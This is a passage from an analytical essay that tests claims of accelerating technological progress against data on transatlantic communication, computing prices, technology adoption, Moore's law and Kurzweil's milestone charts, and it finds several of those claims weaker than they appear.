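The *Great Eastern*, the steamship that laid the 1866 cable, shows how much the assumed growth curve can matter. AI Impacts used the size of British warships as a stand-in for the size of ships in general. If warships were growing linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But their sizes looked more like a hyperbola that rises to infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep following the curve. By many measures, some forty years passed before anyone built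 a bigger one.

### Why message speed stopped improving

A message takes roughly d/v + L/B to cross a direct link, where d is the distance, v the speed of the signal, L the length of the message in bits and B the data rate in bits per second. Engineers can keep raising B, but v cannot exceed the speed of light.

Signals have travelled at close to the speed of light for a long time. The economic historian Alexander Field writes in *Communications* that they travel at about two-thirds of that speed, or 124,100 miles a second, in both telephone wire and the fibre of the internet's backbone. AI Impacts gives 80 per cent for good copper cable and 70 per cent for fibre, so the switch to fibre may have slowed signals slightly. At Field's speed, a signal takes about 28 thousandths of a second to get from New York to London. At the speed of light it would take 19, so even a perfect cable could save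 only nine thousandths of a second.

Most of the reduction in transatlantic delay came with the first working cables. In 1866 an electrician in Ireland had the two Atlantic cables joined at the Newfoundland end and sent a pulse there and back in little more than a second. The one-way time had fallen from ten days by ship to about half a second, a factor of more than a million. Later improvements have reduced the delay by a further factor of about twenty.

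Extra bandwidth makes little difference to a short message once the line is reasonably fast. At eight bits a character, a 140-character message is 1,120 bits. The time needed to send those bits equals the signal's travel time at about 40,000 bits a second, which is slower than a good dial-up modem of the late 1990s. For a long message, bandwidth determines nearly all of the delivery time. A four-gigabyte film would take nine days at 40,000 bits a second, about as long as a steamship crossing, but 32 seconds at a billion bits a second.

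As Field explains, higher bandwidth means that more bits arrive each second, although no single bit travels faster. Engineers can fit more data through a line by shortening each pulse, compressing the data or sending several signals at different frequencies. The physical limit for an ordinary single-core fibre is, by one estimate, about 200 terabits (trillion bits) a second. Engineers can add capacity beyond that by putting several cores in a fibre or laying more cables, but they cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

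### What a message cost

Records for speed and capacity describe what the technology could do, but few people could afford it at first. In August 1866 the cable company charged *Scientific American* £24, or $120 in gold, to send twenty words to its London correspondent, although the published price was £20. The magazine's complaint appears in its *Cost to Message London Is “Exorbitant”*. PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used* gives the tariff as ten dollars a word with a ten-word minimum. The two accounts differ on the price per word, but in both the cheapest message cost about $100, or ten weeks' pay for a skilled workman.

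As a result, most of the cable's capacity went unused. It carried 2,772 commercial messages in three months of 1867, about 5 per cent of what it could have handled, so its capacity would overstate how much people communicated through it by a factor of about twenty. When the company halved the price, its daily revenue rose from $2,500 to $2,800. Business customers saved money by packing whole phrases into single code words, such as "festival", which one fireworks manufacturer used to mean "a case of three mammoth torpedoes".

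By 1903 the price had fallen from £1 a word to one shilling, a twentieth of the original, halving every eight and a half years on average. Transatlantic telephone calls were also too expensive for most people at first. Three minutes cost $75 in 1927, more than $1,000 in today's money, according to *Telephone All Over the World With This Throwback AT&T Advert* (Beckert, 2017). In 1964 AT&T, the American telephone company, was advertising a typical overseas call as a bargain at $12, which was nearly five hours' pay at the average wage.

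*Transport and Communication Costs Indexes, 1920-2025* puts the price of a three-minute call from New York to London at $293 in 1931, in 1993 dollars, and $1 in 2001. This price also halved every eight and a half years. The match is partly luck, since each calculation uses only two dates and the telegram prices are not adjusted for inflation, but there is no sign of acceleration between the two periods. The price of the call then fell to about 25 cents by 2005, 5 cents by 2015 and less than a cent by 2025. It halved every two years from 2001 to 2005, but only about every four years over the next decade.

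Price also stops being a useful measure when it gets close to zero. If a caller pays a flat monthly fee, one more call costs nothing, so a percentage fall in its price is meaningless.

### The world's total capacity

Adding up all the world's equipment avoids relying on a few record-breaking links, but requires deciding what to add. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012) covers 60 kinds of technology, from newspapers to mobile phones, between 1986 and 2007. It counts information in optimally compressed bits, so that a wasteful format doesn't look like extra information, and computing in instructions per second.

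| Activity | Growth per year, 1986–2007 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | 7% | 10 years |
| Storage | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years |
| General-purpose computing | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Computing by specialised chips inside other devices | 86% | 1.1 years |

Broadcasting, mostly television, accounted for well over 90 per cent of the bits communicated. Total communication therefore grew at roughly the rate of the world economy, which Hilbert and López put at 6 per cent a year. Leaving out broadcasting raises the rate to 28 per cent. Both measures are legitimate, but a writer who wants to show rapid growth is likely to prefer the one that excludes broadcasting.

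These rates are averages over 21 years, so they can't show whether growth was speeding up. For storage, Hilbert later estimated that the world could hold 4.6 zettabytes in 2014 (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, or 10^21 bytes). The earlier count was 2.6 exabytes for 1986 and 309 for 2007. If the two estimates are comparable, growth rose from about 25 per cent a year before 2007 to about 47 per cent after it, which is acceleration in the strict sense. The comparison is a little risky because the researchers revise their figures. *The world's technological capacity to store, communicate, and compute information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), the original study, put annual growth in storage at 23 per cent rather than 25, and in general-purpose computing at 58 per cent.

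Annual growth in international internet capacity fell from 68 per cent in 2008 to 40 per cent in 2012, when the total reached 77 terabits a second (Cablefax, *Bad News Good News for Global Internet Capacity*). By 2026 growth had fallen to 23 per cent and the total had risen to 2,259 terabits a second (Brodsky, 2026, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*). The world added about 22 terabits a second of capacity in 2012 and about 420 in 2026, so growth has accelerated sharply by Rosa's looser definition, which looks at the quantity added. In the strict sense growth has slowed, because the percentage rate has fallen by nearly two-thirds since 2008.

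Some of that slowdown may reflect a change in where the traffic goes. Brodsky notes that large content companies run private networks, which are growing faster than the public internet, and that many services store copies of popular material near their users. But growth in overall demand for international bandwidth has slowed too, from 45 per cent in 2020 to 29 per cent in 2024, according to TeleGeography's *Sample our Transport Networks insight*.

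AI barely shows up in these figures. Network operators told Brodsky's firm that AI had not yet caused a surge in public internet traffic. One industry study found AI traffic negligible beside video and social media, although it grew by 90 per cent on fixed networks in 2025. A page of chatbot advice takes far fewer bits than a minute of video, so even a very large change in what people use communication for could be invisible in a count of bits.

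### How quickly people adopt a technology

Adoption times seem to offer the clearest evidence of acceleration. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil lists how many years each of several technologies took to reach a quarter of Americans. The last two columns of the table keep his end dates but count from when the public could first buy the product or service.

| Technology | Kurzweil's start | Years to reach a quarter of Americans | Start of public availability | Years from then |
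|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 1878, first commercial exchange | 33 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 1920, regular broadcasting | 8 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1941, commercial broadcasting | 11 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 1975 | 16 |
| Web | 1991 | 7 | 1991 | 7 |

Kurzweil's own figures fall steadily from 35 years to 7. With the later starting dates, broadcast radio spread almost as fast as the Web, and the personal computer took twice as long as radio. Kurzweil counts radio from the early wireless experiments but counts the Web from 1991, although its underlying network began as ARPANET in 1969. Counted from 1969, the Web would have taken 29 years.

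ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, spread faster than any of them. The Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023* (2025) reports on a survey from early 2025. The share had been 23 per cent in February 2024, so ChatGPT passed a quarter of adults between fifteen and twenty-seven months after its release. But Pew counted everyone who had ever tried it, which is a much easier test to meet than having a telephone at home.

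ChatGPT's worldwide growth has been very fast but is no longer accelerating. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Tech.eu, 2025, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*), so the number doubled about every eight months. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in all, or about one person in seven. Growth over that last year was about 50 per cent, which means a doubling time of about twenty months.

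The threshold can also bias the comparison. Rosa discusses a comparison of radio with the internet that uses a fixed threshold of 50 million people. That was about 40 per cent of the American population in 1930, but it is well under 1 per cent of the world's population today. A product launched worldwide can therefore reach the threshold when nearly everyone has yet to adopt it.

New services also benefit from networks built for older ones. A telephone company had to run a wire to each customer, and the telephone was of little use until other people had one. Most early Web users already had a computer and a telephone line. ChatGPT needed only a browser, was free to try and was useful even to someone whose friends had never heard of it. Its closest historical equivalent may be a popular new radio programme, which could reach millions of listeners in weeks because they already owned radios.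 This supports the continuity claim in one respect, since each layer of technology did make the next one easier to spread, but it also means that the falling adoption times are not independent pieces of evidence.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, uses much broader data, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn fit a model to the growth in each technology's use and infer from the curve when the technology arrived in each country, so they don't need to choose a threshold. On average, technologies arrived 45 years after their invention, and the lag was shorter for newer ones. The range of countries also avoids the usual focus on the United States. But the results still depend on the date chosen for each invention, and the method can't separate the effect of a technology's own appeal from the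 effect of existing networks.

*Five Facts You Need to Know about Technology Diffusion* (2006), an earlier paper they wrote with Emilie Rovito, covers about 115 technologies. Countries that were behind caught up three times as fast with technologies developed since 1925 as with older ones. This is good evidence that adoption has sped up, and it is stronger evidence than any list of famous gadgets.

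Like message speed, though, the delay before a technology arrives has a limit, because it cannot fall below zero. People in much of the world could open ChatGPT on the day of its release. But how much people use a technology once they have it still varies. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that new technologies were reaching poor countries sooner than before, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people used them had widened.

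## Testing whether information technology follows one curve or several

One accelerating curve fits Agrawal's chart of telecommunication links about as well as two steady ones with a break around 1977, and the chart alone can't settle which is right. Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico tried to settle the same question with statistics in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They tested six long data series covering the storage, transport and processing of information. All six had accelerated in the strict sense that their doubling times shrank, but the researchers could not tell whether the growth followed a single curve or two separate stretches.

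### Six series of record-breaking devices

The data came from a 2006 study by Heebyung Koh and the MIT engineer Christopher Magee. They grouped devices by function, regardless of how the devices work, so a punch card and an optical disk can belong to the same series. They tracked three functions, each with and without taking cost into account.

| Function | Performance | Performance for the money | Devices |
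|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Bits per unit of volume | Bits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transport | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second per dollar, adjusted for distance | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Processing | Millions of instructions per second | The same, per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

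Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. Each includes only devices that beat everything before them, so researchers don't have to track every machine ever sold. This rule also partly avoids hindsight bias, since punch cards qualify even though they died out. But a series of records can never fall, and the best device may be one that hardly anybody owns.

Koh and Magee found that progress continued through changes in the underlying technology. They fitted a straight line to each series on a logarithmic scale, which assumes a constant percentage growth rate. If they were right, information technology has improved continuously since the nineteenth century at a constant percentage rate, so it has not accelerated in the strict sense. Magee still preferred "noisy" exponentials two years later, in his slides *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (2008).

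### The shape parameter

A straight-line fit assumes that the trend really is straight, and that each device's distance from the line is independent of its neighbours' distances. Nagy and colleagues checked both assumptions against the data and found both false. They replaced the line with a family of curves:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance and t is the year. The numbers α and β set the curve's starting level and initial steepness, and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(α + βt). The regression estimates the best-fitting λ, and the exponential is rejected unless zero is a plausible value of λ.

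| λ | Shape | Doubling time at the current growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight line | Lengthens by 0.69 years every year |
| 0 | Exponential | Constant |
| −0.1 | Hyperbola raised to the tenth power | Shortens by 0.07 years every year |
| −1 | Simple hyperbola | Shortens by 0.69 years every year |

The regression also has to allow for correlated errors. Suppose one computer is twice as fast as the trend predicts. The next record-holder has to beat it, so it will probably be above the trend too, and treating the two as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence. The model therefore assumes that the errors of two devices have a correlation of e^(−gap/ρ), where the gap is the number of years between them and ρ is estimated from the data. If ρ were ten years, errors ten years apart would have a correlation of 0.37, and errors thirty years apart 0.05.

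With these changes, the estimates of λ were negative and statistically significant in all six series, so the data reject the plain exponential.

A negative λ also implies a finite-time singularity, in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β, when the expression inside the brackets reaches zero. This date is very sensitive to λ. For a hypothetical technology whose performance was doubling every ten years in 1900, the doubling time shrinks to zero in 2044 if λ is −0.1, in 2189 if λ is −0.05, and in 1972 if λ is −0.2. A researcher can therefore be confident that λ is negative without knowing when the singularity would occur. Nagy and colleagues found their own dates much too uncertain to give any meaningful timing. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes a related problem, that the fitted date can move a long way depending on which observation comes last.

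The choice of model is a deeper reason not to use the dates. These curves all belong to the power model that Ord examines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, with r equal to 1 − λ, so any acceleration in them ends in a singularity. The regression could not find acceleration without also producing an end date, so the end date is not an additional finding.

Three of the four researchers, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, nonetheless thought the idea deserved attention. In *The singularity as a phase transition* (2011), they take a fitted singularity as a warning of a change of regime, as Ord does. They complain that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky dismissed finite-time singularities by taking the infinity literally. Treating the singularity as a warning is reasonable, but it matters only if the hyperbola is the right curve.

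### One curve or two eras

Nagy and colleagues also fitted a piecewise exponential with a single break. They used a computer to find the break date that made the data most probable, because people who pick dates by hand tend to find the pattern they expect. Kurzweil's double exponential was another candidate model.

More flexible curves nearly always fit better, so the comparison has to penalise flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with the formula k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. Including the two parameters that describe the errors, the exponential has four parameters, the hyperbolic curve and the double exponential have five each, and the two-piece exponential has six. In a series of 30 records, each extra parameter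 adds 3.4 points to the score, so the two-piece exponential would need to make the data about five and a half times as probable as the hyperbolic curve does to match its score.

It did better than that in five of the six series, all except data rate without cost. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic curve in four of the six.

The researchers judged the differences much too small to rank the three accelerating curves, so they did not take five out of six as favoring a boundary between two eras. The curves lie close together wherever there is data and diverge widely when extended a few decades ahead. The researchers rejected only the plain exponential. The records are therefore compatible with either one process that has been speeding up since the nineteenth century or two processes, each growing at its own steady rate.

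The researchers also objected to the two-piece curve because a model that allows two trends doesn't rule out a third, which makes it a poor guide to the future unless someone can explain the break. They declined to treat their break dates as technological revolutions. A break date is the point where two straight lines fit the data best, and a smooth bend would also produce one.

The paper's appendix suggests a mechanism that could explain the single curve. If an innovation needs many separate things to be ready, its date depends on whichever comes last. With enough fairly independent requirements, a standard result about extreme values, plus some assumptions about cost, gives exactly the family of curves in the regression. That family includes exponential and slower growth, so the mechanism doesn't predict acceleration. A negative λ also requires assuming a latest possible date for the innovation,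 and that date is the singularity. The explanation is rather thin, because the continuity claim needs a reason why λ should be below zero, and the appendix takes λ from the data.

Even the rejection of the exponential has a possible weakness, because errors in the 2011 model fade with time and real ones may not. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) credit later work by Farmer and François Lafond with showing that long-term technological trends are random walks around an exponential. In a random walk, errors accumulate, so a technology can stay ahead of its long-run rate for decades by chance. If so, some of the apparent bend could be random variation.

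All six series bend the same way, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the six are not independent. The cost and performance series for each function cover much the same history, and computers and storage devices share many of their advances. It would be fairer to count three separate confirmations, or perhaps fewer.

### Nordhaus and the 1940s

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus had already found a break in the history of computing. He compared machines with a person doing arithmetic by hand, defining one unit of computing power as the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in eighty seconds. The inflation-adjusted price of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

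Nearly all of that fall came after the Second World War. Nordhaus's regression estimates a separate trend for each decade from 1945 onwards. He reports logarithmic rates, which are shown in the table as ordinary percentages.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
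| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| After 1995 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The best single date for the break was 1944, although the data could not clearly distinguish it from neighbouring years. A cruder comparison of early machines puts pre-war progress at about 3 per cent a year, which is still very slow by later standards.

Nordhaus tested one straight line against two, but data following a smooth curve would also have favoured two. The decade-by-decade rates are better evidence of a step. If computing had followed a hyperbola, its price would have fallen a little faster in each successive decade. Instead, the rate of decline jumped in the 1940s, gradually slowed for forty years and jumped again around 1985. Only the two jumps are clearly significant, and Nordhaus did not explain the slow period before the second.

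The first jump also has an obvious physical cause, as a boundary between periods should. Electronic computers replaced the moving parts of calculators with switched currents. The typical machine ran at less than one cycle per second in 1900–1939 and at 25,000 in the 1940s.

The early data are the weak point. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the figures for only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine could differ by a factor of three. By his count, the world had built only about 690 calculating machines by 1880, so most people were still doing arithmetic by hand.

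The break in the trend might also come from a change in how Nordhaus measured performance. He rated machines by addition speed until about 1944, almost exactly when the trend breaks, and by broader measures afterwards. Two checks suggest that this change did not create the break. Addition speed alone grew at nearly the same rate as the full index from 1900 to 1978. Nordhaus also had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. By that test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times on the index.

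A 1946 contest in Tokyo also fits with slow pre-war progress. The Japanese postal ministry's abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four of five events.

Others have looked at similar data and seen no break in the 1940s. The investor Steve Jurvetson, in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), finds that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression meaningfully changed the long-run trend. The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next?* (1999), saw three growth curves. Performance for a given price doubled every seven years in the first, from 1890 to 1960, and every 2.3 years in the second, from 1955 to 1985.

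Gray and Nordhaus agree on the total improvement from 1890 to 1960 but divide the period differently. Averaging Nordhaus's rates over those years gives one doubling every seven years, the same as Gray's figure, but the average combines fifty-five years in which prices barely moved with fifteen years of very rapid progress. Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues about this problem, saying that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

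For computing, the balance of evidence fairly clearly favors a step in the 1940s over a smooth curve, because a step matches both the rates and the engineering. That date doesn't extend to information technology as a whole, since Agrawal places the break in telecommunications around 1977, more than thirty years later. If both breaks are real, computing and telecommunications entered new periods at different times, much as Koselleck's layers would suggest, and they share no common boundary.

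### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. This trend, known as Moore's law, is the most famous in computing. It does not directly describe speed or price, though people often use the name for those as well.

Moore's law is sometimes explained as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies drew up joint plans to meet it. Magee argues against this in the 2008 slides. Processing power had already improved about ten-million-fold before Moore wrote, and more than forty other technologies had improved roughly exponentially, at rates from 1 to 45 per cent a year, without anyone predicting it. Magee asks whether a similar prophecy about batteries in 1965 would have produced a hand-sized battery able to drive a car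 300 miles. A prophecy was therefore not necessary for exponential growth and could not have been sufficient, but the industry's planning may still have kept the doublings so regular.

Magee also fitted a logistic curve to Moore's original data. The curve levelled off below 10,000, but the actual figure had reached about a billion by 2008, which shows how little early data can reveal about a ceiling.

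Plain exponentials forecast fairly well over shorter periods. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* describes a later comparison of forecasting rules across many industries. Wright's law, which ties falling costs to the total quantity produced, was the most accurate, but a steady exponential in time was nearly as accurate over a few decades. This is consistent with the acceleration in the six long series, because slow acceleration is hard to distinguish from a steady exponential over a short period.

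### The slowdown since 2005

For decades, smaller transistors also used less power, so engineers could pack more of them onto a chip and run it faster without overheating it. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004. Clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores help much more with jobs that can be divided than with tasks that have to run in sequence.

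Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended Koh and Magee's data in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) and found that calculations per dollar were still improving exponentially. Growth in memory capacity, however, was already slowing. The capacity of standard memory chips had quadrupled every three years for two decades, but after 1998 it doubled only every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled just once. Hard-drive prices rose after floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011, and then stayed fairly flat.

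The newest long-run estimates of the price of computing run to 2022. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to recent central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. They also included graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for video but suit machine learning because they do many calculations at once. No one knows exactly how much of the world's computing each type does, so Coyle and Hampton tried different weights for the two.

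| Fall in the price of computing per year | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs only | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| GPUs only (from 2006) | – | 28% | 17% |
| Mixed, GPUs reaching a 5% share | 36% | 19% | 4% |
| Mixed, GPUs reaching a 50% share | 36% | 19% | 17% |

The CPU figures are averages of four tests with quite different results. On the tests of the total work a machine gets through, the price kept falling by roughly 10 per cent a year after 2015. On one test of how quickly it finishes a single task, the price rose by about 15 per cent a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI and other heavy computing may have contributed, along with shortages during the pandemic.

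Specialised chips kept much of the trend going, but how much depends on the assumed weights. With a large share for GPUs, the price fell almost as fast after 2015 as in the decade before, whereas with a small share it nearly stopped falling. Coyle and Hampton write in their abstract that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which the price fell much more slowly after 2005 than before, whatever the mix.

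These are prices per calculation, so they do not reflect growth in the number of AI chips sold. They can still be compared with the 2011 test, and they count against its hyperbola. The hyperbola implies that the price of computing should have halved more and more quickly, but the halving time rose from about a year and a half in 2000–2005 to three and a half years or more after 2015, even with the largest weight for GPUs. The two-piece exponential did not predict the slowdown either, but it could be made to fit by adding another piece. Nagy and colleagues distrusted this freedom to add pieces.

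## Using lists of milestones, and why they tend to show acceleration

Measured data series cover only a few kinds of machine over less than two centuries. Futurists who want a longer record instead list the most important events in history, often starting with the formation of the galaxy or the origin of life, and calculate the time between each event and the next. If the intervals keep getting shorter, they conclude that change is accelerating.

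The usual chart shows the wait from each milestone to the next on the vertical axis and how long ago the first of the two happened on the horizontal axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal steps multiply the number of years by ten. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the best-known list in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). It dates agriculture to 11,000 years ago and the wheel and writing to about 4,900 years ago, a wait of 6,100 years. It dates the Industrial Revolution to 225 years ago and the age of electricity, radio and the car to 100 years ago, a wait of 125 years. In both cases the wait is about 55 per cent of the time between the earlier milestone and the present. As long as that proportion holds, the points lie on a straight diagonal line, and the waits shrink towards zero as the milestones get closer to the present.

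### The law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, who used Modis's list in *The Singularity Is Near*, explains the pattern with a general law of evolution. The argument in Kurzweil (2001), *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next stage, as when engineers use computers to design better computers.
2. Progress therefore speeds up exponentially.
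3. As a technology becomes better value, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.
4. Any single method, or paradigm, follows an S-curve, which levels off when the method's potential runs out.
5. A new paradigm then takes over, and growth continues.

Computing is Kurzweil's main example. He counts five paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and he expected it to end by 2019 and be replaced by three-dimensional chips. He calculated that the computing power a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Nordhaus's prices show a much less orderly history, with hardly any improvement before 1945.

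Kurzweil also gives a mathematical version. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. This gives dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W, and its solution is a double exponential. The solution in the essay has *t* squared in the exponent instead, apparently because of an algebra error. Kurzweil accepts that such growth stays finite.

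The result depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. If discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, growth is slower. For example, if knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of W, it rises only as the square of time. The fifth step also generalises from past cases. Each computing technology so far has had a successor, but that doesn't guarantee another one, or one that improves as fast.

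In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the dates of his two famous predictions. The first, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports, is that AI will match people at every task by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, which he calls the singularity.

AI Impacts traced Kurzweil's 2045 date to a forecast of computing prices, not to the milestone chart. In that forecast, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That is thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. On Coyle and Hampton's figures, a doubling has taken at least three and a half years since 2015. Kurzweil's derivation of 2045 looks unsound on those prices, although the date could still be right for some other reason.

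### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes the rate of progress doubles every decade. The total depends on how the rate changes within each decade.

| Rate used for each decade | Progress 2000–2100 | Progress 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at the start of the decade | 10,230 years | 10 years |
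| Smoothly rising rate | about 14,800 years | 14 years |
| Rate at the end of the decade | 20,460 years | 20 years |

Only the last row matches Kurzweil. The first decade counts as 20 years, the second as 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth, for a total of 20,460. This method applies the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which exaggerates the total by nearly 40 per cent. In the mailing-list post *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Fehlinger (2000) had to shorten the doubling time to about nine and a half years to get close to 20,000 with smooth growth.

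A much bigger difficulty is that nobody has defined a year of progress. The Princeton CITP blog post *How Much Progress?* points out that if progress doubles every ten years, the decade from 1992 to 2002 brought as much progress as the previous million years. Kurzweil could reply that the doubling time used to be longer, but his own figures also have awkward consequences. In *Reinventing humanity*, he puts the twentieth century at about 20 years of progress, and expects another 20 years' worth by 2014 and 20 more seven years later. The period from 2000 to 2021 should therefore have brought twice as much progress as the century that introduced aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers. That may be true of calculations per dollar, but it is hard to think of a broader measure for which it is true.

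Fehlinger applied the same curve to the past. It implies that the forty years from 1960 to 2000 contained 237 years of progress at the 1960 rate. Robert Heinlein's novel *The Door into Summer*, written in 1956, has household robots by 1970. The robots had still not arrived in 2000, after more than 300 years of progress at the 1956 rate, according to the curve. Fehlinger suspects that people's expectations also grow exponentially, in which case the linear view of the future may serve them better even if Kurzweil's curve is correct.

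### A straight line from a steady history

A milestone chart can show smooth acceleration even when events happen at a constant rate. Suppose equally important events happen once every ten years. Historians remember recent events better than distant ones, so a historian making a short list includes one event from ten years ago, one from twenty, one from forty, and so on, doubling the distance each time.

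| Years before the list | Wait for the next event on the list | Written in 1500 | Written in 1900 | Written in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 640 | 220 | 620 | 720 |
| 640 | 320 | 860 | 1260 | 1360 |
| 320 | 160 | 1180 | 1580 | 1680 |
| 160 | 80 | 1340 | 1740 | 1840 |
| 80 | 40 | 1420 | 1820 | 1920 |
| 40 | 20 | 1460 | 1860 | 1960 |
| 20 | 10 | 1480 | 1880 | 1980 |
| 10 | – | 1490 | 1890 | 1990 |

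The wait from one milestone to the next is always half the time between the earlier milestone and the historian's present, so all three historians get the same straight line. Each would conclude that history was accelerating towards a climax in their own lifetime. The historian of 1900 would see no cluster of milestones around 1500, because most of the events that seemed important in 1500 would no longer be on the list.

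In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that lists of milestones may show acceleration because people and history books give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they lie. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as those from four to eight. He thought this might also explain why every age has had prophets of doom.

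*2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) repeats Schmidhuber's own list, in which the intervals halve as they approach a date around 2040. Modern humans leave Africa 2^9 lifetimes before that date, writing appears 2^6 lifetimes before it, and the Chinese invent book printing 2^4 lifetimes before it. Schmidhuber allows an error of about 10 per cent on each date. With lifetimes of 80 years, that gives a window of about 250 years for printing and 8,000 years for the migration. It would be surprising if nothing suitable for the list had happened in periods that long.

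Psychology offers some support. *Scale-invariant temporal history (SITH)* (2017) describes a model of memory in which an animal's precision in telling past events apart falls in proportion to how long ago they happened. The model concerns individual brains, though, and historians have archives, so it is an open question how far their lists follow the same rule.

The chart also gives the present a special place. Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped short of it. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), he extended the line and asked why the singularity was still 40 years away rather than imminent. Kurzweil replied by email that a line on two logarithmic axes cannot validly be extended. If so, the chart is not evidence for any future date. In his online book The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argued more generally that any chart of this kind puts the singularity at time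 zero, which is always now. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he uses "singularity" to mean something like a black hole's event horizon, beyond which it is hard to see, rather than a point of infinity. That clarifies his definition but does not explain why the line should end in 2045 rather than on the date the chart is drawn.

Life surely changed more between 1800 and 2000 than in any two centuries of the Stone Age. The evidence for this comes from tools, populations and living standards, not from milestone charts, which would look much the same if the pace of change had been steady.

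### Does pooling many lists remove the bias?

Modis's first list had 20 milestones, which he chose in a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics suspected bias, so he collected twelve lists from other sources, including an encyclopedia, a museum and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and added one of his own. The thirteen lists contained 302 dates, which he grouped into 28 "canonical" milestones. A date that several authors agree on depends less on one person's enthusiasm for a particular event.

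Pooling lists reduces errors that differ from author to author, but not a bias that the authors share, and all thirteen lists come from people looking back from the late twentieth century. In the imaginary world above, averaging the lists of a thousand historians would make the line straighter without removing the bias.

Modis's lists were also least independent for the twentieth century, the period that mattered most. By his account, only one of the other twelve covered it, which was one reason he added his own. That one was Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. Each second represents about 475 years, and Sagan seems to have looked for something to put in each of the last few seconds, so his milestones for the past 4,800 years are all 400 to 500 years apart and show no acceleration. Modis is probably right to treat this as a distortion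 caused by the format, but the format of other lists could just as easily create an apparent acceleration.

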